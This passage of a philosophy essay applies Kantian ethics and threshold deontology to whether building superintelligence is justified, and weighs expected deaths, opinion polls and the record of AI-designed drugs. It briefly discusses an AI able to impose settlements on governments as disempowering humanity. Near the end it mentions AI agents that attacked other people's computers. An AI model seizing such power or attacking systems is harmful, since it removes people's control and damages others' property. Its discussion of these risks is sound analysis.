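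Cummiskey (1989) presents the first four steps in *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, where he insists that nobody may sacrifice rational beings to make others happier. He draws the last conclusion in the book. Weinstock (2000), in *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism*, quotes him asking how someone who values rational beings could refuse to sacrifice some of them when refusing would mean losing more, which implies that Jim should shoot.

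Kantians usually attack the third step. Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, argues that Cummiskey treats value as something one can identify before deciding how to promote it, whereas for Kant a thing has value because it is an object of rational choice. Kant also says in the *Groundwork* that a person is an end that already exists and that nobody may act against, not an end to be produced. Respecting a colleague does not give someone a reason to want as many colleagues as possible. Kant calls the worth of a person *dignity* to make the same point, that a person, unlike a thing with a price, cannot be exchanged for an equivalent.

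Weinstock raises a related objection. If what matters is having as many rational beings as possible, it should not matter which ones they are. Killing someone so that two new people come into existence would then be as good as killing someone so that two existing people survive. Cummiskey avoids this by counting only what happens to people who already exist, but Weinstock thinks this restriction is ad hoc.

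Cummiskey himself doubts the second step. Tomatoes may be valuable only because some creatures are hungry, he says, but it does not follow that the existence of hungry creatures is valuable in itself. He can consistently doubt the step because he aims to show where Kant's theory leads if one accepts it. But a reader who shares his doubt has no reason left to accept the conclusion.

Cummiskey's challenge to the claim that strict duties always prevail is stronger than the theory he would put in its place. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that an action consists of an act done for a purpose, and that some acts may be wrong whatever they bring about. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) accepts her account of action but asks why the moral law could not still require everyone to promote the good. A lying promise would stop working if everyone made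 one, but if everyone promoted the good, there would be more of it. Kant thought perfect duties limit what people may do for others' happiness, but Cummiskey says Kantians still need to show this.

Cummiskey's theory never allows lives to be sacrificed for happiness, so abundance cannot count in favour of building dangerous AI, though cures and longer lives still can. The verdict then depends only on expected deaths. At a 10% risk, his principle favours waiting up to about 13 years for a safe launch. At a risk of one in a million, the expected toll is 8,200, about as many people as die worldwide every seventy minutes, so the principle would require a launch.

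These sums count only people now alive. If they also counted the loss of every future generation, a 10% risk would be far worse. But then, if some AI systems turned out to be rational beings, replacing humanity with a greater number of them might count as an improvement. Hendrycks fears something close to this outcome from utilitarians at the AI companies.

### Three people in suitcases

One argument against deontology does not require adding up lives, so Kantians who refuse to do that still face it. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a 2026 blog post, takes it from a paper by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. A train is about to kill two people, and someone could stop it by pushing a third person off a bridge into its path. Many people think the push would be wrong. Now suppose that all three are inside suitcases, and nobody, including the three themselves, knows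 who is where. Each has a two in three chance of dying without the push and a one in three chance with it. The push improves everyone's prospects, yet a strict rule against killing still seems to forbid it.

Deontologists have a plausible reply, although the post says they don't. They can say that the push is permissible because everybody in the suitcases would agree to it, and that it would be wrong without the suitcases because the person on the bridge would not agree. The drawback is that an act all three wanted becomes wrong as soon as somebody opens a suitcase and looks. But the reply keeps the idea that a person's agreement matters more than the number of people saved.

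Bostrom's average person, in effect, does not know their own age or health, whereas real people roughly do. If an immediate launch carried a 10% risk of death, not everyone would gain from it, since a child would do better to wait. If the risk were one in a million, nearly everyone would gain. A healthy twenty-year-old who delayed the launch for a year to avoid that risk would be about seven hundred times as likely to die from something else in the meantime. If a successful launch would remove most of those other dangers, even she should want it now. The argument from everybody's agreement does not cover people who would refuse for other reasons, such as disliking the world that superintelligence would create.

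### How many lives lift a prohibition

Many people who think Jim should refuse would hesitate if Pedro were threatening a city. Threshold deontology is the view that strict prohibitions hold until the harm from keeping them passes some very high level. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* adds that the prohibition still applies past that point, but the agent may infringe it. This is a response to the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who objects that the view turns people into "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. If the prohibition still applies, the victim still has a complaint, and whoever sacrificed him cannot treat him as though he had never had a right.

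The more common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, Jim must not kill one person to save 999,999 but may kill one to save a million, and it is hard to see what difference the last person could make. A defender can reply that the threshold is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. This reply removes the exact cutoff but does not explain why the vague region should lie near a million rather than near a thousand, or near nineteen, where people who agree with Williams about Jim would have to put it.

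For AI, the objection matters less than one might expect when the risk is very high or very low. Suppose the threshold is a ratio, so that someone may cause deaths only to prevent many times as many. Suppose again that waiting would make a launch safe and that a launch would end nearly all other deaths. At a 10% risk, even a ratio of ten to one would require the launch to prevent 8.2 billion deaths, which is everybody now alive, or about 132 years of deaths at the present rate. At a risk of one in a million, a ratio of a thousand to one would require the launch to prevent 8.2 million deaths, about as many as occur in seven weeks. So if the alternative is a wait of some months or years, a threshold deontologist can reject the first launch and accept the second without setting the threshold very precisely.

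At levels of risk in between, whether a launch is justified depends on the choice of threshold. At a risk of one in a thousand, a ratio of ten to one would justify a launch if the alternative were a wait of more than 16 months. A ratio of a thousand to one would justify it only if the alternative were a wait of at least 132 years. Threshold deontology does not determine which ratio is right, and many people's estimates of the risk from AI might well fall in this range after some years of safety research.

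### Which catastrophe counts

If the threshold is a fixed number of lives and not a ratio, both sides can claim to have passed it. A builder can point out that 62 million people die every year, so six days of delay would pass a threshold of a million lives and lift the prohibition on endangering people. An opponent can reply that a 10% chance of extinction also passes any reasonable threshold. Even if a ban would otherwise breach a strict duty not to hold back a willing rescuer, the danger would lift that prohibition too. Both sides would then have to return to comparing expected outcomes, as in Bostrom's calculations.

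The builder's appeal to everyday mortality, as it stands, would justify too much. People have always died in enormous numbers. If that were enough to lift strict prohibitions, the prohibitions would never have bound anyone trying to cure disease, and a doctor in 1900 could have experimented on unwilling patients whenever it might have hastened a cure. The builder can fairly answer that no experiment in 1900 could have ended most deaths, and that superintelligence might. But the exception then depends on how likely superintelligence is to succeed, and on whether any less dangerous way of saving the same people is available.

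An opponent who appeals to extinction has a similar problem. If even a tiny chance of extinction lifted every prohibition, she could justify banning almost anything, including playing outside, since Decker's child might catch a deadly new illness there. She could also enforce the ban as brutally as she liked. She too has to say how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance were one in a million, she would be asking people who are dying now to give up their cure to avoid a very small risk.

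At a 10% risk, the builder has the weaker case. Threshold deontology is meant for emergencies in which a forbidden act averts something much worse, but a launch at that risk might kill everyone, including the people it was meant to save. If the launch would wrong the people it endangers, the opponent needs no exception to justify stopping it, just as someone who takes the keys to the lifeguard's lorry needs none. At a risk of one in a million, the launch may wrong nobody, and the government would need an extraordinary reason to stop it.

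## What the duty to help people demands

If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, people who weigh duties against each other may disagree about a launch. The case for building is then stronger if the duty of beneficence is strict, because the head of an AI company can argue that nobody may pass over a chance to help, so it would be wrong not to build superintelligence. If people are free to decide how much they help, the executive may build it or may retire instead.

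### A free Saturday

A nurse who often helps her neighbours has a free Saturday. One of them is moving house and could use help, but the nurse would rather walk in the hills. Kant's readers disagree about whether she may take the walk instead.

The rigorist reading allows someone to pass up a chance to help only if she has a moral reason. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (Galvin 2025) discusses two defenders of this reading, the Kant scholars Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld. Timmermann holds that a chance to help gives people a reason that becomes an obligation unless a weightier moral reason or physical impossibility defeats it. On his view, someone with money to give may choose between Oxfam and the German charity Brot für die Welt, but "part with your money you must". Kleingeld allows one duty to limit another. A student may study for an exam instead of helping people, because developing one's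 talents is also a duty, though she may have to put her studies aside to help an injured hiker.

On the latitudinal reading, which Galvin defends, the nurse may go for her walk simply because she wants to. She must keep other people's happiness among her ends, but she need not take every opportunity to promote it.

Rigorism is less severe than it sounds. Baron and Fahmy point out in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that it does not require anyone to do as much good as possible. The student need not show that an hour with her books does as much good as an hour of volunteering. Reading and talking with friends can also fall under duties, so a rigorist's week may look much like anyone else's. Baron and Fahmy suggest that a rigorist might even count the indirect duty that Kant thinks people have to look after their own happiness, which would let an exhausted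 nurse take her walk if it mattered enough to her happiness.

Galvin still thinks duty would bear on every waking moment, because people in rich countries can nearly always do something useful for somebody. He doubts Kant wanted this. According to notes from Kant's lectures, Kant thought it would be "a cruel restriction" if duty determined everything, even what one eats.

### What Kant wrote about latitude

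The rigorists rely mainly on one sentence in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:390). Kant warns there against treating a wide duty as a licence for exceptions. It serves "only as a permission to limit one maxim of duty by another", as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour. The nurse's wish for a walk is not a duty, so the sentence seems to count against her. Kant also writes of helping "where one can" in the *Groundwork*, and of doing as much as possible under the given conditions in a draft of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Galvin admits that the draft passage is very difficult to reconcile with his reading, but notes that Kant left it out of the published book.

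Galvin's evidence begins one sentence earlier, where Kant writes that the law cannot specify "how much one is to do". A few pages later (6:393), Kant adds that beneficence has "a latitude for doing more or less". Galvin therefore takes the remark about parents as one example of this latitude. Someone can put her parents first, or take a Saturday off, without abandoning the duty to help her neighbours.

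This is hard to reconcile with the word "only". Galvin argues in a footnote that the German word, *nur*, is missing, but the German sentence he quotes in a later footnote contains it. Baron and Fahmy also reject an older reading much like his, that Kant was merely warning people not to give up the maxim of helping altogether. They say an exception is more naturally understood as a temporary departure from a rule that stays in force.

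Galvin has a better argument, based on the difference between the two kinds of duty. Perfect duties also leave a choice of means. Someone who owes five dollars can repay it in cash or by cheque, but cannot choose to repay only one dollar. If wide duties allowed only a choice of means, they would not differ from perfect duties in the way Kant says they do. Galvin also cites a lecture in which Kant mentions ignoring "a case of distress that I had no obligation to relieve". A rigorist can allow for such cases only when helping is impossible or conflicts with another duty.

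Kant's test for maxims supports Galvin too. The indifferent man's policy fails the test because he gives up all hope of being helped. A policy of helping often, though not always, leaves him a good chance of being helped, and he can will something uncertain without contradiction. Galvin concedes that nobody is likely to prove either reading conclusively. Kant's sentence about limiting one duty by another favours the rigorists, but the rest of his theory fits the latitudinal reading better.

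The case of the rescuer with a boat and only one stranded person shows that this latitude has limits. The best explanation is that someone who refuses to help when the need is desperate and the help is easy either never adopted other people's happiness as an end or has dropped it. In the same way, a father who says that his daughter's education matters to him, but will not cross the room to sign her school form, does not really have her education as an end.

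An engineer who, like Coxon, declines to work on superintelligence shows nothing of the kind, because building it is not an easy rescue.

### Discretion for the sake of the person helped

While Galvin and the rigorists argue about how much freedom the helper has, the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman asks what that freedom is for. In *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, Herman (2014) argues that it is "not a benefit for the agent of the duty" but is necessary for the duty to achieve its aim. She discusses gifts, where a rule that fixed what to give would defeat the purpose of giving, because a good gift has to suit the person who gets it. Help is similar, since people need different things.

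On this view, people can choose what to do to fulfill the duty, but that choice gives them little freedom to do nothing. Herman's example is gratitude. Nobody can say exactly what a person owes a benefactor, but someone with many debts of gratitude is not permitted to ignore one just because there are so many.

Herman also thinks a gift can be too large. If someone gives a colleague a new car, the two are no longer quite equals, even if the giver wanted nothing in return. A company that gave people cures, wealth and centuries of life would make them far more dependent on it than the car makes the colleague on the giver. The woman with motor neurone disease would hardly refuse a cure for that reason, but it matters to her whether the cure is a medicine that any factory can make or a service that the company can switch off.

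Anyone who acts on a duty also has what Herman calls a duty of due care, which includes paying attention, preparing and not rushing. It is an imperfect duty too, and it makes carefulness part of helping people properly. A company that rushed to cure the sick without a plan for controlling what it built would not be helping properly, even if things turned out well.

Herman's earlier work is more permissive about the needs of strangers. Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, discusses her claim that people may put their own concerns, and those of people close to them, ahead of a distant stranger's dire need without weighing one against the other. Herman's reason is that people need some goods, such as education, to act effectively at all. Wilson replies that the stranger needs these goods just as much, so the two sets of needs must be compared. He proposes ranking such interests using Kant's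 distinction between moral health and moral prosperity. Such a ranking would presumably put curing a fatal disease in a woman of fifty before giving healthy people several more centuries of life, which account for most of the years in Bostrom's calculation.

### Debts to the sick

Some failures to help breach a perfect duty. A driver who knocks a cyclist off her bicycle cannot justify leaving her in the road by citing the latitude that imperfect duties allow. He caused her injury, so she has a claim on him that she does not have on passers-by.

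People may also owe help if they profit from the injustice that made others need it. Suppose a landowner pays starvation wages because the law stops his workers from leaving, then sends them food at Christmas. The food is worth only a fraction of what he has taken from them. In a passage that Baron and Fahmy quote (6:454), Kant writes that the rich have the means to help mostly because a government has unjustly favoured them. He asks whether their help can "really deserve to be called beneficence at all". Baron and Fahmy take him to hint that the affluent should regard much of what they give as a matter of justice.

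Profiting from somebody's need does not by itself create a duty to help them. A cancer specialist earns her living because other people have tumours, but she has not wronged her patients and does not owe them free treatment.

No AI company caused motor neurone disease, so none owes people who have it a cure as compensation. A company's founders and investors may owe part of their wealth to unjust laws, as Kant thought rich people generally do, but they can repay that debt with money or existing medicines, without building superintelligence. A debtor may not repay one creditor by gambling with another's house, and launching superintelligence would risk everyone's lives, including those of the company's creditors.

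A stronger case would be a company that raised money by appealing to cancer patients' hopes and then spent it on something else. It would have profited from the patients' need by misleading people, and the patients could fairly demand a serious effort to cure cancer. If a company's AI helped a terrorist make a virus, the company might owe the victims treatment and much more. In both cases the obligation comes from something the company did. A company does not owe a cure for every disease merely because it might be able to find one.

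### Whose idea of happiness

Without a debt of this kind, the builders have to rely on beneficence, and Kant insists that people decide for themselves what their happiness consists in. He makes an exception for young children and the insane, but writes of anyone else that "I can benefit him only in accordance with his concepts of happiness" (6:454), and not by forcing a gift on him. Baron and Fahmy add that a helper may refuse to provide things he does not think will make the other person happy, unless that person has a right to them, and that nobody has a duty to promote immoral ends. The helper still may not decide for other people what they ought to want.

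Suppose the farmer has thought about a launch with a 1% risk of killing everyone, and opposes it. She is content with the years she expects to have, and she cares most that her children grow up and take over the farm. A company that launches anyway, partly to give her a longer life, has forced a gift on her. By Kant's standard it has not been beneficent towards her, even if the launch succeeds and she lives to 300.

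The company may answer, correctly, that she need not take the treatments, but she cannot avoid the danger. It may also say that it was acting for the sick people who wanted a cure, not for her. Its action could then be beneficent towards them, but it could not count her among the people it was trying to help. Bostrom's model counts another 1,400 years of life for the average person, whether or not that person wants them. If beneficence is the reason for launching, years that people do not want should not count in favour of launching, while the danger to those people still counts against it.

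Children are a harder case because Kant lets adults decide for them. But an adult who decides for a child has to consider what the child could lose, and a healthy child usually loses little by waiting for a safer launch.

The woman with motor neurone disease can use Kant's point against a halt. Her idea of happiness includes being alive in five years, and she would accept a risk far higher than 1% to live that long. If officials stopped her because they thought she ought to make peace with death, they would be acting paternalistically. This is a good reply to anybody who thinks long lives are bad for people. But it doesn't count against a halt that protects others, since officials could support one while agreeing completely with her about what would make her happy.

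Still, a launch that nearly everybody wanted would be very different from one that most people dreaded.

### Who would take the gamble

Many people want what the builders promise. The LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes a series of online polls of Americans that began in 2025. In one, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% said they would not. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 American adults for National Geographic in which 61% said they would stop their biological age at a particular year.

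The wish for a longer life may not be very strong. Only 16% of the people in the National Geographic poll would delay retirement to gain ten healthy years, and 15% would give up their favourite food. Some probably didn't take the question seriously, but the answers hardly suggest that people value extra years above nearly everything else. Abundance is more divisive. In the LessWrong polls, just 51% favoured a world in which everyone could live well while doing whatever work they liked, with robots doing the rest, and 25% opposed it.

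Far fewer people want superintelligence. In the LessWrong polls, 6% of respondents thought building it was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. If these samples resemble the population, at least two in five Americans would like to live forever but think building superintelligence is a bad idea. The pollster adjusted the samples to match the census, but the respondents were people who answer online questions for small rewards, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

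An Australian survey came closer to offering people the gamble. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of 933 respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Accepting would give them more years of life on average. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left could expect about 59.

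In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If a catastrophe meant extinction, the delay would avoid about 370 million expected deaths from AI, while about 620 million people would die of other causes during those ten years. Someone who only counted deaths, and who expected launching AI now to prevent nearly all of those other deaths, would not wait. But Noetel doesn't describe the trade as including that benefit, and respondents may have expected much less from AI.

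People may also distrust an offer that sounds too good to be true, as several readers of the LessWrong post suggested. The 20 years on offer is much less than the 1,400 in Bostrom's example, so some who refused might accept if offered more years. No respondents in these polls were asked about a real chance of extinction in return for an end to ageing.

The Australians who did not refuse matter too. Presumably they would accept a risk of at least 1%, and if other countries are similar, so would billions of other people. In a poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% of Americans agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. Almost half disagreed that creating it would be wrong regardless of the benefits. Those statements were about AI in general, not superintelligence, but the responses suggest that many people feel some duty to build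 it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

So the builders can claim a great many willing beneficiaries, but not everybody. These polls also don't amount to the consent Häggström demands, because answering a pollster doesn't authorise anyone to act.

### A laboratory's duty to build

If a laboratory claims a duty to build superintelligence, in Kant's terms that duty must belong to the people who run it, since only persons adopt ends. On Galvin's reading, beneficence gives them a good reason to pursue cures with AI, but they would do no wrong by working on malaria instead, or by stopping work at five. They therefore cannot say that duty leaves them no choice. But they also may not keep their fortunes and do almost nothing for others. Galvin remarks that a $5 cheque to Oxfam from Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, would hardly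 count as beneficence.

On Herman's view, the laboratory's staff may choose how to help, but their choice must depend on the people they mean to help. They misuse that freedom if they pick the project that excites them most and then assume that everyone else must want it. They would have to find out what the sick need and what the farmer fears, and attend carefully to both.

Rigorism gives the builders more support. The staff could not abandon the search for cures merely because it had become dull or unprofitable. But they would have to apply the same standard to the rest of their work. They could hardly choose a lucrative advertising product over a medicine that people needed more, unless the profits paid for something better. Rigorism also does not let the duty to help override a perfect duty, since Kleingeld and Galvin both accept that perfect duties take precedence over imperfect ones.

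Even if a launch breaches no perfect duty, rigorism requires people to help but doesn't require them to do so by building superintelligence in particular. Timmermann lets them choose between equally good means, such as the two charities in his example. If superintelligence were the only possible cure for the woman with motor neurone disease, the staff would need a moral reason not to build it, such as a serious danger to everybody else. If a safer kind of AI could cure her just as soon, they could fulfil the duty without building superintelligence.

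## Whether the benefits can be had without the risk

Beneficence requires people to care about the health of others and to act on that concern, but it lets them choose how. A dangerous way of helping therefore needs its own justification whenever a safer one would serve the same end.

Suppose a man drives his injured daughter to hospital across a crowded playground. If there is no other way to get there in time, he has at least a partial excuse. If the road would have taken a minute longer, he cannot excuse himself by saying that her life was at stake, because the road would have saved her too and endangering the children gained him only a minute.

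The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, even for someone who thinks beneficence can sometimes override a strict duty. If ordinary medicine and safer AI would cure cancer by 2050, and superintelligence would cure it by 2035, then taking the risk would gain fifteen years of cures, which is a great deal but much less than a cure for cancer. By the earlier count of deaths, a launch with a 10% risk would need a head start of about 13 years just to prevent as many deaths as it would be expected to cause.

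### Only superintelligence, and soon

The builders' best answer is that only superintelligence can end ageing or cure most diseases, and that it would do so soon. They need both claims. Most people now alive would die before the cures arrived if superintelligence took fifty years to produce them. Taking the risk would also bring little extra benefit if safer AI could produce the cures almost as quickly.

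Prominent people in the industry predict quick results. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in April 2025 that the end of disease might come "within the next decade or so". He also quotes an August 2026 post in which Amodei gave five to ten years for most diseases. Pearlman, a sceptic, jokes that the estimate had not changed in the sixteen months between them. This is a little unfair, since the predictions came from different people and Amodei's is shorter.

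Neither man said that only superintelligence could do it, and Hassabis spoke just of "the help of AI". Many people who work on medicines also doubt the dates. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, hopes that AI will lead to better drugs but is "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases in the next ten years.

### AI medicines in trials

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, describes a Phase III trial that compared it with an existing pill in 606 adults. After 16 weeks, the skin was completely clear in 36.5%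 of those who took zasocitinib and 13.9% of those who took the existing pill. People dispute whether AI discovered zasocitinib, because the company that found it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

Rentosertib fits the label better. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial, says that about 5 million people have the disease and live three to four years on average after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company went from the protein to a candidate drug in about 18 months; *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as typical.

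*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial, in which doctors in China gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for up to 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. That is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally only declines. But each group had about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

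The largest success owes less to AI. Merck and Moderna make a vaccine for each melanoma patient from a sample of the patient's tumour. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, say that AI chooses which features of the tumour to attack. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports a Phase III trial with 1,137 patients whose tumours had been surgically removed. All were assigned an established cancer drug, and two-thirds were also assigned the vaccine. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the rest. It is too early to say how many more people will survive.

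There have also been failures, including one that matters to the woman with motor neurone disease. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, the most common form of her illness, but the drug never got past an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Another company, Recursion, tested a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. It was safe, but Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) says there was little evidence that it worked.

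Existing AI has helped produce some useful medicines, but nothing like a cure for most diseases. Builders can fairly say that the safer route looks slow. Whether superintelligence would be much faster depends on what is causing the delay.

### What slows a cure down

According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI collects, Phase I drug trials take several months, Phase II up to two years, and Phase III one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% of those pass Phase II, and 25–30% of those pass Phase III, so only six or seven in every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three.

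Better AI could greatly reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials. If every drug that entered trials worked, the same number of candidates would yield about fifteen times as many medicines. But doctors would still have to confirm that each one worked, which takes about two years on the FDA's figures, even when everything goes quickly.

Intelligence alone may not remove the cause of some of the failures. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks AI has become good at making molecules that act on a chosen target in the body, but that scientists often do not know which target causes the disease and so make molecules for the wrong one (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). In 2024, about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in development involved only 37 targets, because companies favor the few they trust.

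Koller expects AI to transform human health eventually, but she thinks researchers must first measure much more of what happens in human bodies. Animal data are a poor substitute for human data on some of the worst diseases. Neurodegenerative diseases, unlike protein folding, work differently across species.

Then somebody has to make the medicine and get it to people. The melanoma vaccine needs a separate product for each patient, which is harder to supply to millions than a pill. Trials are also a huge practical task, and Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski consulted, doubts that AI will soon take over enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of hospitals. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the trials to a single slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no faster than an old Toyota. Amodei also warned in June 2026 that the systems for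 testing medicines might not keep up with the flow of new candidates, according to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*.

Drugs designed by a superintelligence would also have to go through trials and regulatory approval, so these delays reduce the time that the dangerous route would save. A superintelligence might eventually predict a drug's effects so well that regulators would drop most of the trials. But people would then be taking drugs based on the predictions of a system whose aims they could not independently check, and whether they can trust such a system is the main thing in dispute.

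Governments can also speed up the trials without building anything dangerous. Shaywitz points out that a biomarker, an early measurable sign that a treatment is working, could let some trials finish sooner. Researchers first have to show that the biomarker predicts how patients will do. That is expensive, and a company that pays for it may help its competitors as much as itself, so he suggests that charities and public funders may have to pay instead. A government that halted the development of superintelligence but neglected this research would struggle to justify the delay to patients waiting for treatments.

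### Deaths from diseases that doctors can cure

Many of today's deaths could be prevented without new science. The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis killed about 1.23 million people in 2024 and malaria about 610,000. A few months of antibiotics cure most tuberculosis patients. The UN estimates that about 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria or birth complications that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Deaths from tuberculosis and deaths of children under five together make up about a tenth of all deaths worldwide.

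These figures count against the claim that beneficence requires superintelligence. AI company executives who want to save lives could start tomorrow, at almost no risk to anyone, by paying for antibiotics and mosquito nets. Because such alternatives exist, the fact that people are dying cannot by itself show that the executives must build a superintelligence.

Those building AI could reply that they can pay for mosquito nets as well. They would be right, and it would be absurd to forbid medical research until everyone had a net. A better reply is that nets will not save the woman with motor neurone disease, or anyone dying of old age. If nobody died of tuberculosis or in early childhood, some 56 million people would still die every year, most of them from diseases that doctors can at best delay. There are already many safer ways to fulfil the duty of beneficence, but none of them can replace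 a cure for ageing.

The tuberculosis figure also bears on how soon a cure for ageing would help people. Doctors have had drugs that cure tuberculosis since the early 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Effective HIV treatment reached rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed it went without for at least another decade. A cure for ageing would have richer and more impatient customers, so companies would probably mass-produce it sooner. But the poor, who Bostrom thinks would benefit most from an early launch, might still get it last.

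### Is there too little to go round?

The UN's food agency and its partners estimate that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024. Yet the world's food supply provides roughly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, more than most people need. People mostly go hungry because they are too poor to buy food or because a war has cut them off from it, and a bigger harvest somewhere else does not change that.

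Other benefits depend more on production. If the world's output were shared equally, each person would have around $60 a day at American prices. That is about twenty times the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, but less than a third of the American average. Better sharing of current output could therefore end the worst poverty, but giving everyone a comfortable American life would take far more production. In practice, growth has also done more for the poor than sharing has. Growth in China lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty after 1980, with little help from richer countries.

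AI could do a great deal of good by raising production, but this does not obviously require superintelligence, since less powerful AI can also make workers and factories more productive. Greater production does not determine who gets the goods. If a few companies owned the machines that did nearly all the work, people whose labour nobody needed could be poor even though the world was very rich.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that poverty and climate change are hard to solve largely because many people and governments would have to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution for even a brilliant mind to find.

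The paper admits that a superintelligence might discover a cheap remedy for climate change, which could make some of the bargaining unnecessary. People would buy very cheap clean power without a treaty, for instance. But where people refuse to share, the AI would have to persuade or force them. An AI that could impose a settlement on every government would have come close to disempowering humanity, which is one of the catastrophes people want to avoid.

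### Intelligence and autonomy

The paper gives a more general reason to doubt the promised benefits. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit different lives, so knowing that an AI is called "superintelligent" is not enough to know which human problems it could solve. Perhaps an AI with every ability to the highest degree could solve anything soluble, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited system might lack the ability a particular problem required.

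It also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that greater intelligence needs greater autonomy. An AI that solves problems beyond human reach must be free to set its own goals as it works, and some of those goals could be bad for people. If this is right, it is awkward for both sides, because the autonomy that makes the AI useful also makes it dangerous, and no tool for the hardest problems can be safe.

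AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, and it did so without choosing any goals of its own. That is good reason to think that the benefits of AI don't always require systems that set their own goals. Planning a long programme of research on ageing may well require more independence than AlphaFold had. But people can divide such a programme into parts, give AI the parts that suit it and decide for themselves what to do next, though the research would be somewhat slower.

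The paper concludes that the benefits are too speculative to justify serious risks, such as extra climate damage from AI's energy use. Part of its case is weaker now, because it relied on the failings of earlier AI systems and on the claim that there was no good reason to assume fluency with language would lead to scientific creativity.

### From mathematics to medicine

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked the proof. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. Anyone who had said a year or two earlier that such problems were decades beyond AI would have been badly wrong. Builders can reasonably ask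 why they should trust people who now say the same about ageing.

This is the best reply to the sceptics, and it should make them less sure of their dates. How much it proves about medicine depends on how medical researchers test their ideas. In mathematics, the work is done once a computer has checked the proof, and an AI can try thousands of ideas in the time it takes to treat one patient. Koller, like Pierson, points out that AI improves fast where feedback is quick. Feedback is often quick when designing a molecule to fit a known target, so progress there could be as sudden as it was in mathematics. It is slower when researchers are trying to find out why a person's nerve cells are dying, because much of the evidence does not exist until somebody collects it from patients.

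Treatments for ageing may be the slowest to test, because confirming directly that one lets people live to 150 would take most of a century. Researchers can instead use "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from signs such as proteins in the blood, and The Rundown AI reports an early signal from such clocks in the rentosertib trial. But nobody yet knows whether someone whose clock slows down will live longer.

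A builder can answer that nobody needs proof of a 150-year life at the outset. A treatment that gave people ten more healthy years would keep them alive until the next treatment, which could do the same. This is sensible, but it means that ageing would end through a series of ordinary medical advances, each with its own trials. Safer AI could contribute to such a series too, and a ten-year delay would do less harm if the early advances arrived during it.

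The record in mathematics also supports the other side. The systems that solved these problems are not superintelligent. If they can settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to settle for more than 150 years, AI may be able to do much of the thinking that medicine needs without becoming superintelligent.

Those systems can still do harm. Unlike AlphaFold, they are general, as were the OpenAI agents that attacked other people's computers in the summer. A halt that allowed AI like today's would keep many of the benefits and some of the danger. Allowing only narrow tools would be safer, but it would give up much more help for the sick, and supporters of such a halt could not say that patients would lose little.

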